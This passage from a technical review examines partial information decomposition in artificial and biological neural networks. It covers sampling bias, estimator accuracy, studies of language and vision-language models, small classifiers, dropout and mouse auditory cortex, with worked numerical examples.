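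Computers round activations, often to 16 bits. Each unit can still take up to 65,536 values, so a layer of a few dozen units will rarely produce the same pattern twice.

### The dispute over binning

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) avoided infinite values by sorting the activations into bins. For each hidden layer, they calculated the mutual information of the binned activations with the input and with the label. They plotted these two values against each other in what they called the information plane, and followed each layer's path during training.

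Saxe and colleagues and Goldfeld and colleagues showed in 2019 that the network's true mutual information is infinite or constant, so these numbers were not estimates of it. In Ehrlich and colleagues' account of the dispute, the binned values at best measure geometric clustering, meaning how closely the activations bunch together. If training squeezes a unit's activity from the whole range between 0 and 1 into the range between 0 and 0.1, an estimate with ten bins drops from 3.32 bits to zero. But each picture still produces its own activity, and the next layer can still distinguish the pictures because it receives the unrounded number.

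One remedy is to add random noise to each activation, as Goldfeld and colleagues did. The information becomes finite because nearby activations can no longer be distinguished with certainty. Ehrlich and colleagues instead trained and analysed networks whose activations can take only a few values. Unlike binning, this rounding is part of the network, so later layers receive only the rounded values. This preserves the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. When activations are binned only for analysis, a later layer can appear to contain more information about the input than the layer that feeds it.

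Both remedies still require someone to choose a resolution. If a unit's activity is Gaussian and the added noise has a tenth of its standard deviation, the unit carries at most ½ log₂(1 + 100) = 3.33 bits. If the noise has a hundredth, the limit is 6.64 bits. The network itself has to work at the chosen resolution, so the estimate describes a real property of the modified network. To draw conclusions about an ordinary language model, researchers have to show that the noise or rounding leaves its behaviour largely unchanged.

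### Sampling bias

Even when the information is finite, we have to estimate it from a sample, and samples look less random than their source on average. If we toss a fair coin twice, both tosses show the same side half of the time, and the entropy calculated from the observed frequencies is then 0 bits. Otherwise it is 1 bit, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits, although the true entropy is 1 bit. For a variable with *K* possible states and a reasonably large number of samples *N*, the entropy estimate is too low by about (*K* − 1)/(2*N* ln 2) bits on average.

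Mutual information can be written as H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y). The joint table of X and Y has |X| × |Y| cells, where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of states, so the joint entropy suffers the largest underestimate. Since we subtract it, the mutual information comes out too *high*:

bias ≈ [(|X||Y| − 1) − (|X| − 1) − (|Y| − 1)] / (2*N* ln 2) = (|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1) / (2*N* ln 2).

Consider two units and a target that are all independent of each other, each with ten bins, and 1,000 samples. One unit appears to carry 9 × 9/(2,000 ln 2) = 0.058 bits about the target. The pair has a hundred joint states, so it appears to carry 99 × 9/(2,000 ln 2) = 0.643 bits. The PID equations then give

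synergistic − redundant = 0.643 − 0.058 − 0.058 ≈ 0.53 bits.

The true values are all zero, but under the MMI measure the units would seem to have 0.06 bits of redundancy and 0.58 bits of synergy, so a researcher could easily conclude that they encode the target jointly. Sampling bias favours synergy over redundancy because the number of joint states multiplies with each added unit. Reducing the pair's bias to 0.01 bits would take about 64,000 samples. Using two bins per unit instead of ten would bring the false net synergy below 0.01 bits even with 1,000 samples, but would discard most of the detail in the activity.

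Panzeri and Treves (1996) proposed calculating the bias directly and subtracting it. This requires knowing how many joint states can occur, but an empty cell in the table may represent a state that is impossible or one that is just rare.

Shuffling avoids this question. Randomly reassigning the target values to the samples destroys any real relationship, so the average information over many shuffles can be subtracted from the original estimate to correct for bias. Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017) used random permutations to correct their estimates in *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*. For the independent units above, the correction works well on average because the shuffled data have the same bias as the original data. Single estimates still scatter around zero, so corrected atoms can be negative even under a non-negative measure.

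Shuffling can also overcorrect when the relationship is strong. Suppose a unit has ten levels and its level always matches one of ten equally common classes, so only ten of the hundred cells in the joint table can contain samples. With 1,000 samples, the uncorrected estimate is only about 0.006 bits below the true 3.32. The shuffled data spread over the whole table and give an estimate of 0.058 bits. Subtracting that from the uncorrected estimate makes the result about 0.065 bits too low, ten times the original error.

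Better corrections also need a minimum amount of data. In *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007) recommended combining a shuffling procedure with a second, general-purpose correction. They reported that the estimates are unbiased as long as each stimulus has at least as many trials as there are possible responses. Two units with ten bins each have 100 possible joint responses, so ten target values would require at least 1,000 samples. Three units would require 10,000, and four would require 100,000.

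These corrections were designed for mutual information. Work on the bias of PID atoms is more recent. *Sampling bias corrections for accurate neural measures* (Koçillari, Lorenz and Engel, 2024) develops corrections for PID and applies them to 53,117 pairs of mouse neurons. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) covers both binned data and Gaussian estimates.

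### The number of atoms

Adding units also adds atoms. The table shows how quickly the atoms outnumber the mutual informations that constrain them, one for each group of sources.

| Sources | Atoms | Mutual informations | Joint states with ten bins per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 100 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 | 100,000 |
| 6 | over 7.8 million | 63 | 1,000,000 |

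Ehrlich and colleagues do not regard this growth as a fault of PID, since information can be spread over several variables in that many ways. But the growth rules out fully decomposing even a small layer.

The simplest way around this problem is to study pairs of units. Tax and colleagues sampled pairs of neurons from a small network's hidden layer, calculated the atoms for each pair, corrected them by shuffling, and averaged the results. However, pairs cannot reveal synergy that requires three units. Suppose three units are each active half of the time, independently of one another, and the target is whether an odd number of them are active. No pair carries any information about the target, but all three units together carry 1 bit.

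Coarse-graining combines units into a few groups and treats each group as one source. Ehrlich and colleagues used coarse-graining and random subsets of neurons to estimate representational complexity, the average number of neurons one has to observe together to obtain a piece of information. They proved bounds on the error that coarse-graining introduces into this average. Coarse-graining cannot show how the information is divided within a group.

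One can also calculate only selected atoms or sums of atoms. Tax and colleagues note that with I_min, the redundancy common to all units, the synergy that needs all of them, and each unit's unique information can be computed without the remaining atoms. This reduces computation but not the amount of data needed, because the synergy calculation requires probabilities for every joint state, and twenty units with two states each have more than a million. *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reduces the output to three scores for each input feature: its mutual information with the target, its contribution to synergy, and how much of its information is redundant.

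### Estimators and known answers

Most PID research has dealt with discrete or discretized variables, as Milzman and Lyzinski (2021) point out in *Signed and Unsigned Partial Information Decompositions of Continuous Network Interactions*. Estimators for continuous variables replace binning with other assumptions. The best test of an estimator is an artificial dataset for which the correct atoms are known.

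**Gaussian estimators** assume that the variables are jointly Gaussian, so that variances and correlations contain everything there is to know. Sheelo, Golan and Pakman (2026), in *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form*, derived an exact formula for Bertschinger's measure with two sources and a target of any dimension. They choose directions in the target's space along which the two sources can be compared separately. In direction *i*, let λᵢ be the variance of the target that remains when S₂ is known, divided by the variance that remains when S₁ is known. Then

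unique to S₁ = ½ Σᵢ max(0, log₂ λᵢ).

For example, suppose a target has two independent components, each with variance 1. S₁ reduces the variance of the first to ¼ and carries no information about the second, while S₂ does the reverse. The ratios are 4 and ¼, so each source has ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit of unique information, and there is no redundancy. This is a continuous version of the two-bit copy, and Bertschinger's measure gives the same result for the discrete version.

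The Gaussian methods are very accurate when their assumption holds. The formula's results differed by less than 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ bits from those of two older methods that search for the answer step by step. *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) had already tested one of these older methods on targets that split into independent one-dimensional parts with known atoms, and found errors below 10⁻¹². The formula's main advantage is speed. An analysis of brain scans took Sheelo and colleagues 14.5 minutes instead of a projected 21 days.

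Without regularisation or dimensionality reduction, the calculation still requires more samples than the dimension of the target plus that of the larger source. For example, a target and two sources with 1,000 dimensions each would need more than 2,000 samples. Even with enough samples, sampling bias would remain, and Sheelo and colleagues recommend resampling to correct it. *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) derives separate formulas for more than two sources.

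Assuming the data are Gaussian is the larger risk. Zhao and colleagues applied invertible nonlinear functions to each variable in Gaussian data, which changes the shape of the distributions but none of the atoms. In the largest test, the correct values were 5.71 for redundancy, 1.01 for the first source's unique information, 0 for the second's, and 0.57 for synergy. Even with a million samples, the method from *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) returned 1.48, 0, 1.97 and 0.13, assigning all the unique information to the wrong source.

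**Nearest-neighbour estimators** assume no particular distribution. They infer how densely the samples lie around each point from the distance to its closest neighbours. *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* reports that existing continuous PID estimators that accept any number of sources use this approach or related kernel methods. If a unit exactly copies a continuous target, the true mutual information is infinite. The standard nearest-neighbour formula, which Kraskov and colleagues published in 2004, instead gives a finite value that depends on the sample size. With three neighbours, it gives about 8.6 bits for 1,000 samples and 12.0 bits for 10,000.

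**Optimisation-based estimators** search directly for the distribution Q in Bertschinger's definition. For discrete variables with few states, this is a convex problem, so a solver can't get stuck in a local optimum. The usual implementation, CVX, therefore finds the right atoms for whatever probability table it receives. Errors in the table, from coarse bins or too few samples, cause errors in the atoms.

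**Neural estimators** handle sources with too many dimensions for a table. BATCH, by Liang and colleagues, trains neural networks to represent Q and repeatedly rescales their output so that each source keeps its observed relationship to the target. Zhao and colleagues' own method, Flow-PID, trains invertible networks that reshape the variables until they are roughly Gaussian, and then applies a Gaussian estimator. They compared the two on artificial datasets that each contained only one kind of information:

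| Only information present | Correct amount | BATCH | Flow-PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Unique to the first source | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Unique to the second source | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Synergistic | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Both methods identified the dominant atom each time, but they underestimated synergy more than any other atom. On the purely synergistic dataset, BATCH found about a quarter of the synergy and reported 0.11 of redundancy that did not exist. Comparing the amounts of synergy and redundancy that such an estimator reports is therefore risky.

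BATCH and Flow-PID can give very different results on real data. For UR-FUNNY, a dataset for detecting humour, BATCH's largest atom was the synergy between video and text, at 0.11. Flow-PID put synergy at 0.03 and the text's unique information at 1.19. Nobody knows the correct values, but the atoms cannot add up to more than 1 bit because the label has only two values, funny or not. Flow-PID's add up to 1.26, so it can give implausible estimates on real data even though it did better on artificial data.

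### Two studies at scale

Two studies from 2026 show what researchers have to simplify to apply PID to large models. Neither measures single neurons, but anyone who does will face the same choices.

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, asked how much 26 models rely on the image, the text, or the two in combination. Their target is the model's own answer, so the decomposition doesn't use the correct answers. BATCH needs a target with few values, so they chose multiple-choice questions with two to four options. They averaged the internal representations of each image into one vector and did the same for the text. To find out what a model would answer from the text alone, they replaced the image representation with random noise of matching mean and spread. They did the same to the text representation to find out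 what it would answer from the image alone. BATCH learned Q from 1,500 to 3,246 questions per dataset, and they calculated the atoms on a further 500 to 1,083.

On MMBench, a general test of visual reasoning, models with more synergy were more accurate (rank correlation 0.75) and lost more accuracy without the image (0.81). On two datasets that depend more on specialised knowledge or subtle relations, the correlations with accuracy were 0.36 and 0.43. Removing the image is an independent check that supports using synergy to rank the models on MMBench. It doesn't show that the estimated amounts of synergy are right, and BATCH's record on artificial data suggests caution about them.

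Xiu and colleagues also tested whether their choices affected the results. When they summarised the representations differently, synergy on MMBench stayed the same to three decimal places for two of four models. They interpret this as robustness, but it could also happen if the estimate depended almost entirely on the models' answers rather than on the representations that serve as sources.

SLIDER, by Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, looks for repetition in a model's written reasoning. The sources are the current step and all the steps before it, and the target is the final answer. A single piece of reasoning provides only one sample, so another language model generates up to 50 variants of each problem with different numbers but the same steps. A small text-encoding model turns each step and answer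 into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into ten groups. The group numbers form a probability table, which goes to CVX. A step counts as repetitive if

redundant − η × (the larger of the step's unique information and the synergy) > 0,

where η is a constant of at least 1. On a benchmark in which annotators had marked redundant steps, the method reached an accuracy of 61.9%, about ten percentage points above the better of two simpler methods.

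Fifty samples are far too few for a table with a hundred joint source states and ten answers, and the first-order formula no longer applies. For independent variables with ten equally likely groups, where the true information is zero, a direct calculation gives 1.2 bits for each source and 2.8 bits for the two together, out of a possible 3.32. SLIDER's groups are neither independent nor equally common, so its bias will differ, but Halder and colleagues do not report correcting for it.

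Halder and colleagues used 1,000 variants for three example problems, and for one of these they also varied the number of groups. At the fourth step, going from 10 to 20 groups raised the synergy from 0.12 to 0.34 bits and the redundancy from 0.36 to 0.50 bits. Finer groups may capture real information, but sampling bias would also produce an increase. They stress that the largest atom stayed the same at each step they tested, but the number of groups can change whether a step counts as repetitive. With η = 1.25, the value they used for this problem, the fifth step scores 0.15 with 10 groups and counts as repetitive. With 20 groups, their figures give a score of 0.6985 − 1.25 × 0.5653 = −0.008, and the step no longer counts as repetitive.

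They also found that reasoning with more repetitive steps tends to be longer, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.95 across models and datasets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score for a whole piece of reasoning counts its repetitive steps, and longer reasoning usually has more steps to count.

### Information that later layers cannot use

Even a perfect estimate of mutual information does not show how easily the rest of the network can use the information. It counts everything an ideal observer could work out from the activations, however difficult the decoding. Encrypting a layer's activity with a fixed, reversible code would not change its mutual information with the label, but the next layer could probably do nothing with the encrypted activity. By the data processing inequality, no hidden layer contains more information about the label than the raw pixels do,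 so mutual information with the label cannot show any benefit from processing the image.

Xu and colleagues (2019) and Kleinman and colleagues (2020) responded by limiting how an observer can decode the activations. Xu and colleagues first choose a family of decoders, such as all linear ones. Usable information is then how much better, in bits, the best decoder in the family can predict the target with the activations than without them. It can increase from one layer to the next, because a layer can make information easier to decode. It also avoids the trivial results from the start of this section, since a sufficiently simple decoder cannot recognise 50,000 pictures by the last decimals of their activations. Alain and Bengio had earlier trained linear decoders on each layer of a network, and Ehrlich and colleagues cite their results as a sign that representations become simpler in deeper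 layers.

The result now depends on the choice of decoders, and a poor choice can hide the synergy that PID is supposed to find. For example, the unit that fires when exactly one of a dog and a car is present carries one bit, all of it synergy. A linear decoder given both features cannot predict the unit better than chance, so the usable information is zero and PID has nothing to decompose. A decoder with one hidden layer recovers the whole bit. For the result to be informative about a particular network, the family of decoders would have to match what that network's later layers can compute.

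## Neurons in small classifiers, with the class label as target

Classifiers are the easiest networks to analyse with PID. Their purpose is to predict the label, so the label is an obvious target, and the information about it has a known limit (3.32 bits for ten equally common classes). Most such analyses date from before 2025 and cover networks with at most a few dozen neurons. They show what PID can reveal when good labels exist, and therefore what a substitute for the label would have to match.

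### From shared to separate information

Tax and colleagues trained 100 restricted Boltzmann machines on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each network has a visible layer for the data and a hidden layer of 20 neurons, with connections only between the two layers. They call the networks generative because each one learns the joint probability of pictures and labels, but the target of the decomposition is the digit label. The label is also part of the visible layer, so a hidden neuron's probability of firing depends on both the pixels and the label. Some of the neuron's information about the digit may therefore come straight from the label and not from the picture.

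Tax and colleagues sampled pairs of hidden neurons at successive points in training and used I_min to decompose each pair's information about the digit. Most of this information was redundant early on, but unique information later overtook redundancy, which they interpret as neurons specialising. Synergy rose slowly throughout. They report the same pattern with Ince's and Bertschinger's measures, which is reassuring because I_min compares only how much information the neurons carry, not whether it is the same information.

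Two simpler measurements changed along with the atoms. The average mutual information between pairs of hidden neurons rose quickly, peaked partway through training and then fell almost to zero. The information that each neuron carried about the digit increased at first in all of them. It then kept increasing in about half of the neurons but fell back to low values in the rest, even though the network as a whole kept improving. Tax and colleagues have no firm explanation for this drop, but they suggest that training may have settled in a local optimum, or that the neurons whose information fell contribute mainly in combination with others.

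The neurons that lost information about the digit still switched on and off. Average entropy stayed between 0.8 and 0.9 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for a neuron that is either on or off. Their activity must have reflected something other than the digit, perhaps the slant or thickness of the strokes, or the randomness built into these networks. An analysis with the digit as target can't distinguish between these possibilities.

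Tax and colleagues also compared fully trained networks with 20 to 500 hidden neurons. The error rate fell from about 20% in the smallest network to about 5% in the largest, but each neuron carried less information about the digit in larger networks. They then measured the synergy that requires every neuron in a group. As a share of the group's information, this synergy peaked in larger networks when the group was larger. They conclude that bigger networks spread information over more neurons. The effect is small, since the share was roughly a fifth for pairs but at most a few hundredths for groups of five or more.

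### Representational complexity

Pairs cannot show how many neurons one needs to observe in general. Ehrlich and colleagues therefore decomposed whole layers of five neurons. For each atom α, let *m*(α) be the smallest number of neurons that together give access to it. An atom available from neuron 1 alone, or from neurons 2 and 3 together, has *m* = 1. Representational complexity is the average of *m*, weighted by the size Π(α) of each atom:

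C = Σ Π(α) · *m*(α) / I(S₁, …, Sₙ; T).

Consider a layer of three neurons, each active half of the time and independent of the others. The label has two parts. One is a copy of neuron 3, and the other records whether exactly one of neurons 1 and 2 is active. The label therefore has four equally likely values and contains 2 bits. Reading the copied bit takes one neuron and reading the other bit takes two, so

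C = (1 bit × 1 + 1 bit × 2) / 2 bits = 1.5.

This calculation assumes that each bit forms a single atom. Ehrlich and colleagues used I_sx, which can split a bit across several atoms. A direct calculation with I_sx assigns 0.948 bits to single neurons, 0.807 to pairs and 0.245 to all three together, which gives a complexity of about 1.65.

The choice of redundancy measure matters even more for some two-neuron layers:

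| What the label contains | I_min and MMI | Bertschinger and colleagues | Shared exclusions (I_sx) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The states of both neurons (the two-bit copy) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| Whether exactly one of the two is active | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.42 |

In the second row, I_sx gives less than 2 because of the unique information that offsets its negative redundancy. The discrepancy shrinks when neurons have more levels. Ehrlich and colleagues report 1.89 for neurons with eight levels, where the label depends on whether exactly one of the two is above a threshold. A single value of C is therefore hard to interpret, but comparing layers with the same number of neurons and levels is safer.

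Their MNIST network allows such a comparison because it has three consecutive layers of five neurons with eight levels each. Over 20 training runs, complexity decreased during training and from each of these layers to the next. A larger network for CIFAR10, with two final hidden layers of five neurons, showed the same trend after a plateau of about ten epochs (passes through the training data). Its complexity ended close to 1, so nearly all the information about the class was available from single neurons.

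One possible explanation is that the hidden layers come to resemble the output layer, which has one neuron per class. Ehrlich and colleagues proved that this output code has a complexity of exactly 1. To test the explanation, they trained MNIST networks to output the digit as a four-bit binary number, a code with a complexity of 1.46. Complexity in the hidden layers rose briefly after about ten epochs and then fell below 1.46, so resemblance to the output code can't be the whole explanation.

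They compared the result with local intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many numbers are needed to describe the activations near a given point. Intrinsic dimension also ended lower than it began, but showed no consistent order across the layers. The label may account for the difference, because intrinsic dimension reflects everything that varies in a layer, whether or not it helps identify the digit. An alternative decomposition by Reing and colleagues, which also used the label as target, didn't show the decrease from layer to layer either.

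All of these complexities were measured on the training pictures. Towards the end of training, complexity was higher on test pictures than on training pictures. The gap was largest in networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest that representational complexity might help researchers study overfitting. In the shuffled case, though, sampling bias is a simpler explanation for the gap. The test labels were also random, and accuracy on them was at chance, so there was no real information about them to decompose. Any measured information must have come from coincidences in a finite sample. Such coincidences look synergistic, especially in a layer with 8⁵ = 32,768 possible joint states.

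### Layers with more than five neurons

For wider layers, Ehrlich and colleagues first tried random subsets, drawing five neurons at a time from a layer of ten. Complexity again fell during training, but it varied a great deal between subsets. A subset's complexity can also be lower or higher than the layer's. It can be lower because a subset, like a pair, misses any synergy that requires more neurons than it contains. It can be higher if two sampled neurons carry a bit only in combination while a neuron outside the sample carries the same bit alone.

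Ehrlich and colleagues found that complexity is high early in training, when an analysis of pairs of neurons misses the most. Tax and colleagues observed the redundancy-dominated phase in pairs, and larger groups may have behaved differently.

Coarse-graining gives firmer results. With groups of *d* neurons as the sources, the complexity C′ of the groups limits that of the neurons:

C′ ≤ C ≤ *d* · C′.

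The lower limit holds because *k* neurons belong to at most *k* groups, and the upper limit holds because *k* groups contain *dk* neurons. For example, with ten neurons in five pairs and C′ = 1.2, the complexity of the layer lies between 1.2 and 2.4. With 1,000 neurons in five groups, the upper limit is 200 times the lower one, and Ehrlich and colleagues acknowledge that the limits become too loose to be useful for large networks. The proof also has a gap, because it compares weighted sums atom by atom, which is valid only if no atom is negative, and I_sx allows negative atoms.

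They also noted that I_sx lacked an efficient estimator for continuous activations. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) has since addressed this, but the number of atoms remains an obstacle for any such estimator.

### Dropout, redundancy and damage

A layer can have a complexity of 1 in two very different ways. Each piece of information might be in a single neuron, and be lost if that neuron is removed, or many neurons might hold copies of it. Dropout, a common training method that turns off randomly chosen neurons at each step, should encourage copies because it prevents the network from depending too much on any one neuron.

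Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, measured how dropout affects redundancy. They used the joint state of the next layer as the target instead of the class label, so their atoms describe what neurons pass on rather than what they encode about the class. They trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons on two logic gates: COPY, which outputs the first of two input bits, and XOR, which outputs 1 only when exactly one of them is 1.

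When Proca and colleagues increased the proportion of silenced neurons from zero to one half, the redundant share of the information in the hidden layers rose for both the COPY and XOR gates. In the COPY networks, the first hidden layer received less redundant and less synergistic information from the input, which the researchers attribute to the loss of the irrelevant second bit. The XOR networks kept both bits, since the task requires them.

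They then permanently removed neurons from the trained networks, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. They ranked neurons by their average synergy with the other neurons in their layer. Removing the most synergistic neurons first did more damage, particularly in XOR networks. After training with dropout, COPY networks withstood the removal of more than half of their neurons, even when the most synergistic were removed first, but XOR networks remained sensitive to this kind of removal.

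In other experiments, an agent in a simulated 3D environment had to move forwards or backwards to reach a reward. The correct direction was the output of a logic gate whose inputs were the types of barrier around it. Synergy increased when agents moved from a two-bit XOR task to a three-bit version, although they never fully mastered the harder task. It did not increase when the agents only had to travel further to the reward.

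Proca and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, whose hidden layer receives its own previous state as input, to judge which of two stimuli was stronger. The target here was the hidden layer's next state, according to an earlier version of the paper (Proca, Rosas and colleagues, 2022). Each network learned two tasks, with the relevant stimuli arriving through either the same set of inputs or different sets. When training alternated between the tasks, so that the networks had to retain both, synergy was higher for tasks with different sets of inputs. When the networks learned tasks with different sets of inputs one after the other, they partly forgot the first, and synergy was lower.

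From these results, Proca and colleagues conclude that redundancy provides robustness, unique information reflects specialisation, and synergy serves to integrate different sources. The evidence on synergy is weaker than it looks, because their main results use MMI with a joint target. For two neurons, MMI defines synergy as

I(S₁, S₂; T) − max[I(S₁; T), I(S₂; T)],

which is simply what the less informative neuron adds to the other. Suppose one neuron handles the first task and another handles the second, and each passes one independent bit to a different neuron in the next layer. Proca and colleagues describe such a division of labour as unique information. But this is the two-bit copy, in which MMI finds synergy and no unique information.

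Higher synergy in a network with two sets of inputs could therefore mean either that its neurons combine them or that separate neurons carry each one. Proca and colleagues repeated their analyses of the gates and the simulated agents with I_min, which has the same flaw. The removal experiments don't distinguish between the two possibilities either, because removing neurons that add a lot of information would probably do damage whether or not the network combines that information with anything else. Solving XOR does require combining the inputs, so the interpretation may be correct for those networks, but this measure can't confirm it.

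### Counting copies without choosing a measure

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, returned to the MNIST classifier with two averages that don't depend on the choice of redundancy measure. The average degree of redundancy is the number of individual neurons that can each provide a typical piece of information about the target:

r̄ = Σᵢ I(Sᵢ; T) / I(S₁, …, Sₙ; T).

The average degree of vulnerability is the number of individual neurons without which a typical piece would be lost:

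v̄ = Σᵢ I(Sᵢ; T | all other neurons) / I(S₁, …, Sₙ; T).

In the three-neuron layer above, only neuron 3 carries information by itself, so r̄ = 1/2. Removing any one of the three neurons loses one bit, so v̄ = 3/2. Adding a fourth neuron that duplicates neuron 3 would change both values to 1. Gutknecht and colleagues use this four-neuron layer to show that layers with different structures can have the same averages, since a layer in which every piece of information is carried by exactly one neuron also has r̄ = v̄ = 1.

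Their classifier closely resembled the one Ehrlich and colleagues had used, again with three layers of five neurons. Vulnerability fell during training in every layer and every run. Redundancy rose sharply in the first epoch, and by the end of training the two deeper layers had higher redundancy and lower vulnerability than the first. So label information does become available from single neurons, as the falling complexity had suggested, but several neurons carry the same information.

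They also trained networks while silencing one randomly chosen neuron of a layer in each pass. This reduced that layer's vulnerability by a factor of about 100 and left accuracy almost unchanged, while redundancy increased only moderately. Dropout therefore does more to remove the dependence on particular neurons than to duplicate information in single neurons.

Information about the class can remain after any one neuron is removed, even if no neuron provides it alone. Suppose the class *t* and a random number *r* can each be 0, 1 or 2, and three neurons have the activities *r*, *r* + *t* and *r* + 2*t*, modulo 3. One neuron alone gives no information about the class, but any two determine it. Both r̄ and v̄ are then zero.

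A neuron's contribution to v̄ also predicted how much test accuracy fell when Gutknecht and colleagues removed that neuron alone from the ordinary networks, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Common indicators of importance, such as the size of a neuron's weights, mostly did not predict this loss. Removing one neuron reduced accuracy by 2.8% to 16.9% on average in the ordinary networks, and by less than 0.3% in layers trained with dropout. Removing a neuron with zero vulnerability can still reduce accuracy, because the later layers have fixed weights and may not be able to use the remaining copy of its information.

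Proca and colleagues used average pairwise synergy to predict damage. Gutknecht and colleagues point out that two neurons can have high synergy even when the rest of the layer preserves everything they carry. Similarly, they note that the unique information Tax and colleagues found in pairs need not be unique within the whole layer.

For example, suppose that ten of 20 neurons fire only for the digit 3 and the other ten fire only for the digit 7. With ten equally common digits, each neuron carries 0.469 bits about the label, and the layer carries 0.922 bits. Averaged over all pairs, I_min gives 0.33 bits of unique information and 0.30 bits of redundancy. The neurons have specialised by that standard, even though ten neurons carry each piece of information, r̄ is about 10, and the layer would lose no information if any one neuron were removed.

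Gutknecht and colleagues consider their results consistent with this kind of grouping. It is doubtful that the Boltzmann machines grouped their neurons this way, because the average mutual information between those neurons had fallen almost to zero by the end of training. Large groups of identical neurons would have kept it high.

### Taking the label away

Some of these measurements don't need labels. Tax and colleagues could have calculated the entropy of each neuron and the mutual information between neurons on unlabelled pictures. The peak in that mutual information marked when redundancy about the digit began to decline. Proca and colleagues' next-layer target would also work in an unsupervised network. But neither those measurements nor that target would have shown that half of the neurons in the Boltzmann machines lost information about the digit. Representational complexity, r̄ and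 v̄ can be calculated for any target, but are undefined without one.

The most obvious replacement is the input itself, and Ehrlich and colleagues suggest comparing it with the label to separate information that is relevant to the task from information that isn't. By itself, however, the input is a poor target. A unit's information about an input that determines it is just the unit's entropy, so for two units the PID equations give

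redundant − synergistic = H(S₁) + H(S₂) − H(S₁, S₂) = I(S₁; S₂).

The result depends only on how often the units are active, separately and together, not on what they respond to. Mutual information is also never negative, so synergy can never exceed redundancy, however the units divide the information about the class. Two units that reveal the class only in combination would look unrelated.

Gutknecht and colleagues used the input as the target in an autoencoder, a network that learns without labels by compressing pictures and then reconstructing them. Using photographs of faces and layers of up to 2,048 units, they found more redundancy in the reconstructing layers than in compressing layers of the same size. In the narrow layer between the compressing and reconstructing layers, redundancy increased and vulnerability decreased as they added units. They suggest that larger layers have more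 room for copies of the same information.

The size of the dataset could produce the same pattern. Suppose 128 units each take one of eight levels, assigned at random to each of 10,000 pictures. Each unit has an entropy of about 3 bits, for a total of 384 bits, but together the units can carry at most the log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits needed to identify the picture. This gives r̄ ≈ 29, even though the levels were assigned at random. The picture can still be identified after any one unit is removed, so v̄ is practically zero. With only 12 units, r̄ would be about 2.7. Gutknecht and colleagues rounded activations partly at random, so the input may not have determined the units exactly. Even so, attributing the redundancy to learning would require comparing the trained autoencoder with an untrained one, or with random codes like these.

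## Biological neurons, with the stimulus as target

Unlike most artificial units, a brain cell responds differently each time the same picture or sound is presented, so the information its responses carry about the stimulus depends on how reliably they distinguish one stimulus from another. Neuroscientists can therefore use the stimulus as the target, since they know exactly what they presented but not which categories the brain sorts it into.

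### Synergy minus redundancy

Studies of this kind are older than PID. In 1993, Gawne and Richmond asked how independent the messages of neighbouring cells in a monkey's visual cortex are. In 2003, Schneidman, Bialek and Berry analysed what synergy, redundancy and independence mean for groups of cells. The usual index in this tradition compares what two cells reveal about the stimulus together with what they reveal separately:

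index = I(S; R₁, R₂) − I(S; R₁) − I(S; R₂),

where S is the stimulus and R₁ and R₂ are the two responses. Researchers read a positive value as synergy and a negative one as redundancy, but the index is the same as interaction information (synergy *minus* redundancy), which can be near zero when there is a lot of both.

Koçillari, Celotto and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioural relevance of redundant and synergistic stimulus information between functionally connected neurons*, reanalysed recordings from the auditory cortex of mice. The mice heard either a low tone (7 or 9.9 kHz) or a high one (14 or 19.8 kHz) and had to lick a waterspout only after a low tone. The recordings used calcium imaging, which tracks a fluorescent signal that rises when a cell fires. The researchers inferred the firing from this signal and noted only whether a neuron was active at all within a third of a second.

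They chose 20 neurons from each of 12 sessions, all of which carried significant information about both the tone and the mouse's decision. They used Bertschinger's measure, with the tone's category (low or high) as the target. They compared unlinked pairs of neurons with pairs linked by Granger causality, meaning that one neuron's past activity helps predict the other's. The table shows the average amounts in bits.

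| Trials | Pairs | Joint information | Redundant | Synergistic | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | linked | 0.402 | 0.121 | 0.093 | −0.027 |
| Correct | unlinked | 0.386 | 0.105 | 0.097 | −0.007 |
| Incorrect | linked | 0.123 | 0.012 | 0.053 | 0.040 |
| Incorrect | unlinked | 0.130 | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.053 |

For unlinked pairs in correct trials, the index is almost zero, although redundancy and synergy each make up about a quarter of the joint information. The decomposition shows that the index is positive in incorrect trials because redundancy falls to about a tenth. Synergy is also lower in these trials, so the positive index is not evidence that mice make mistakes when their neurons become more synergistic.

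That conclusion depends partly on the redundancy measure. The two neurons of an unlinked pair together carry 0.393 bits in correct trials and 0.077 bits in incorrect ones. If no atom is negative, average synergy can range from 0 to 0.19 bits in correct trials and from 0.053 to 0.092 bits in incorrect ones. These ranges overlap, so another measure could reverse the comparison.

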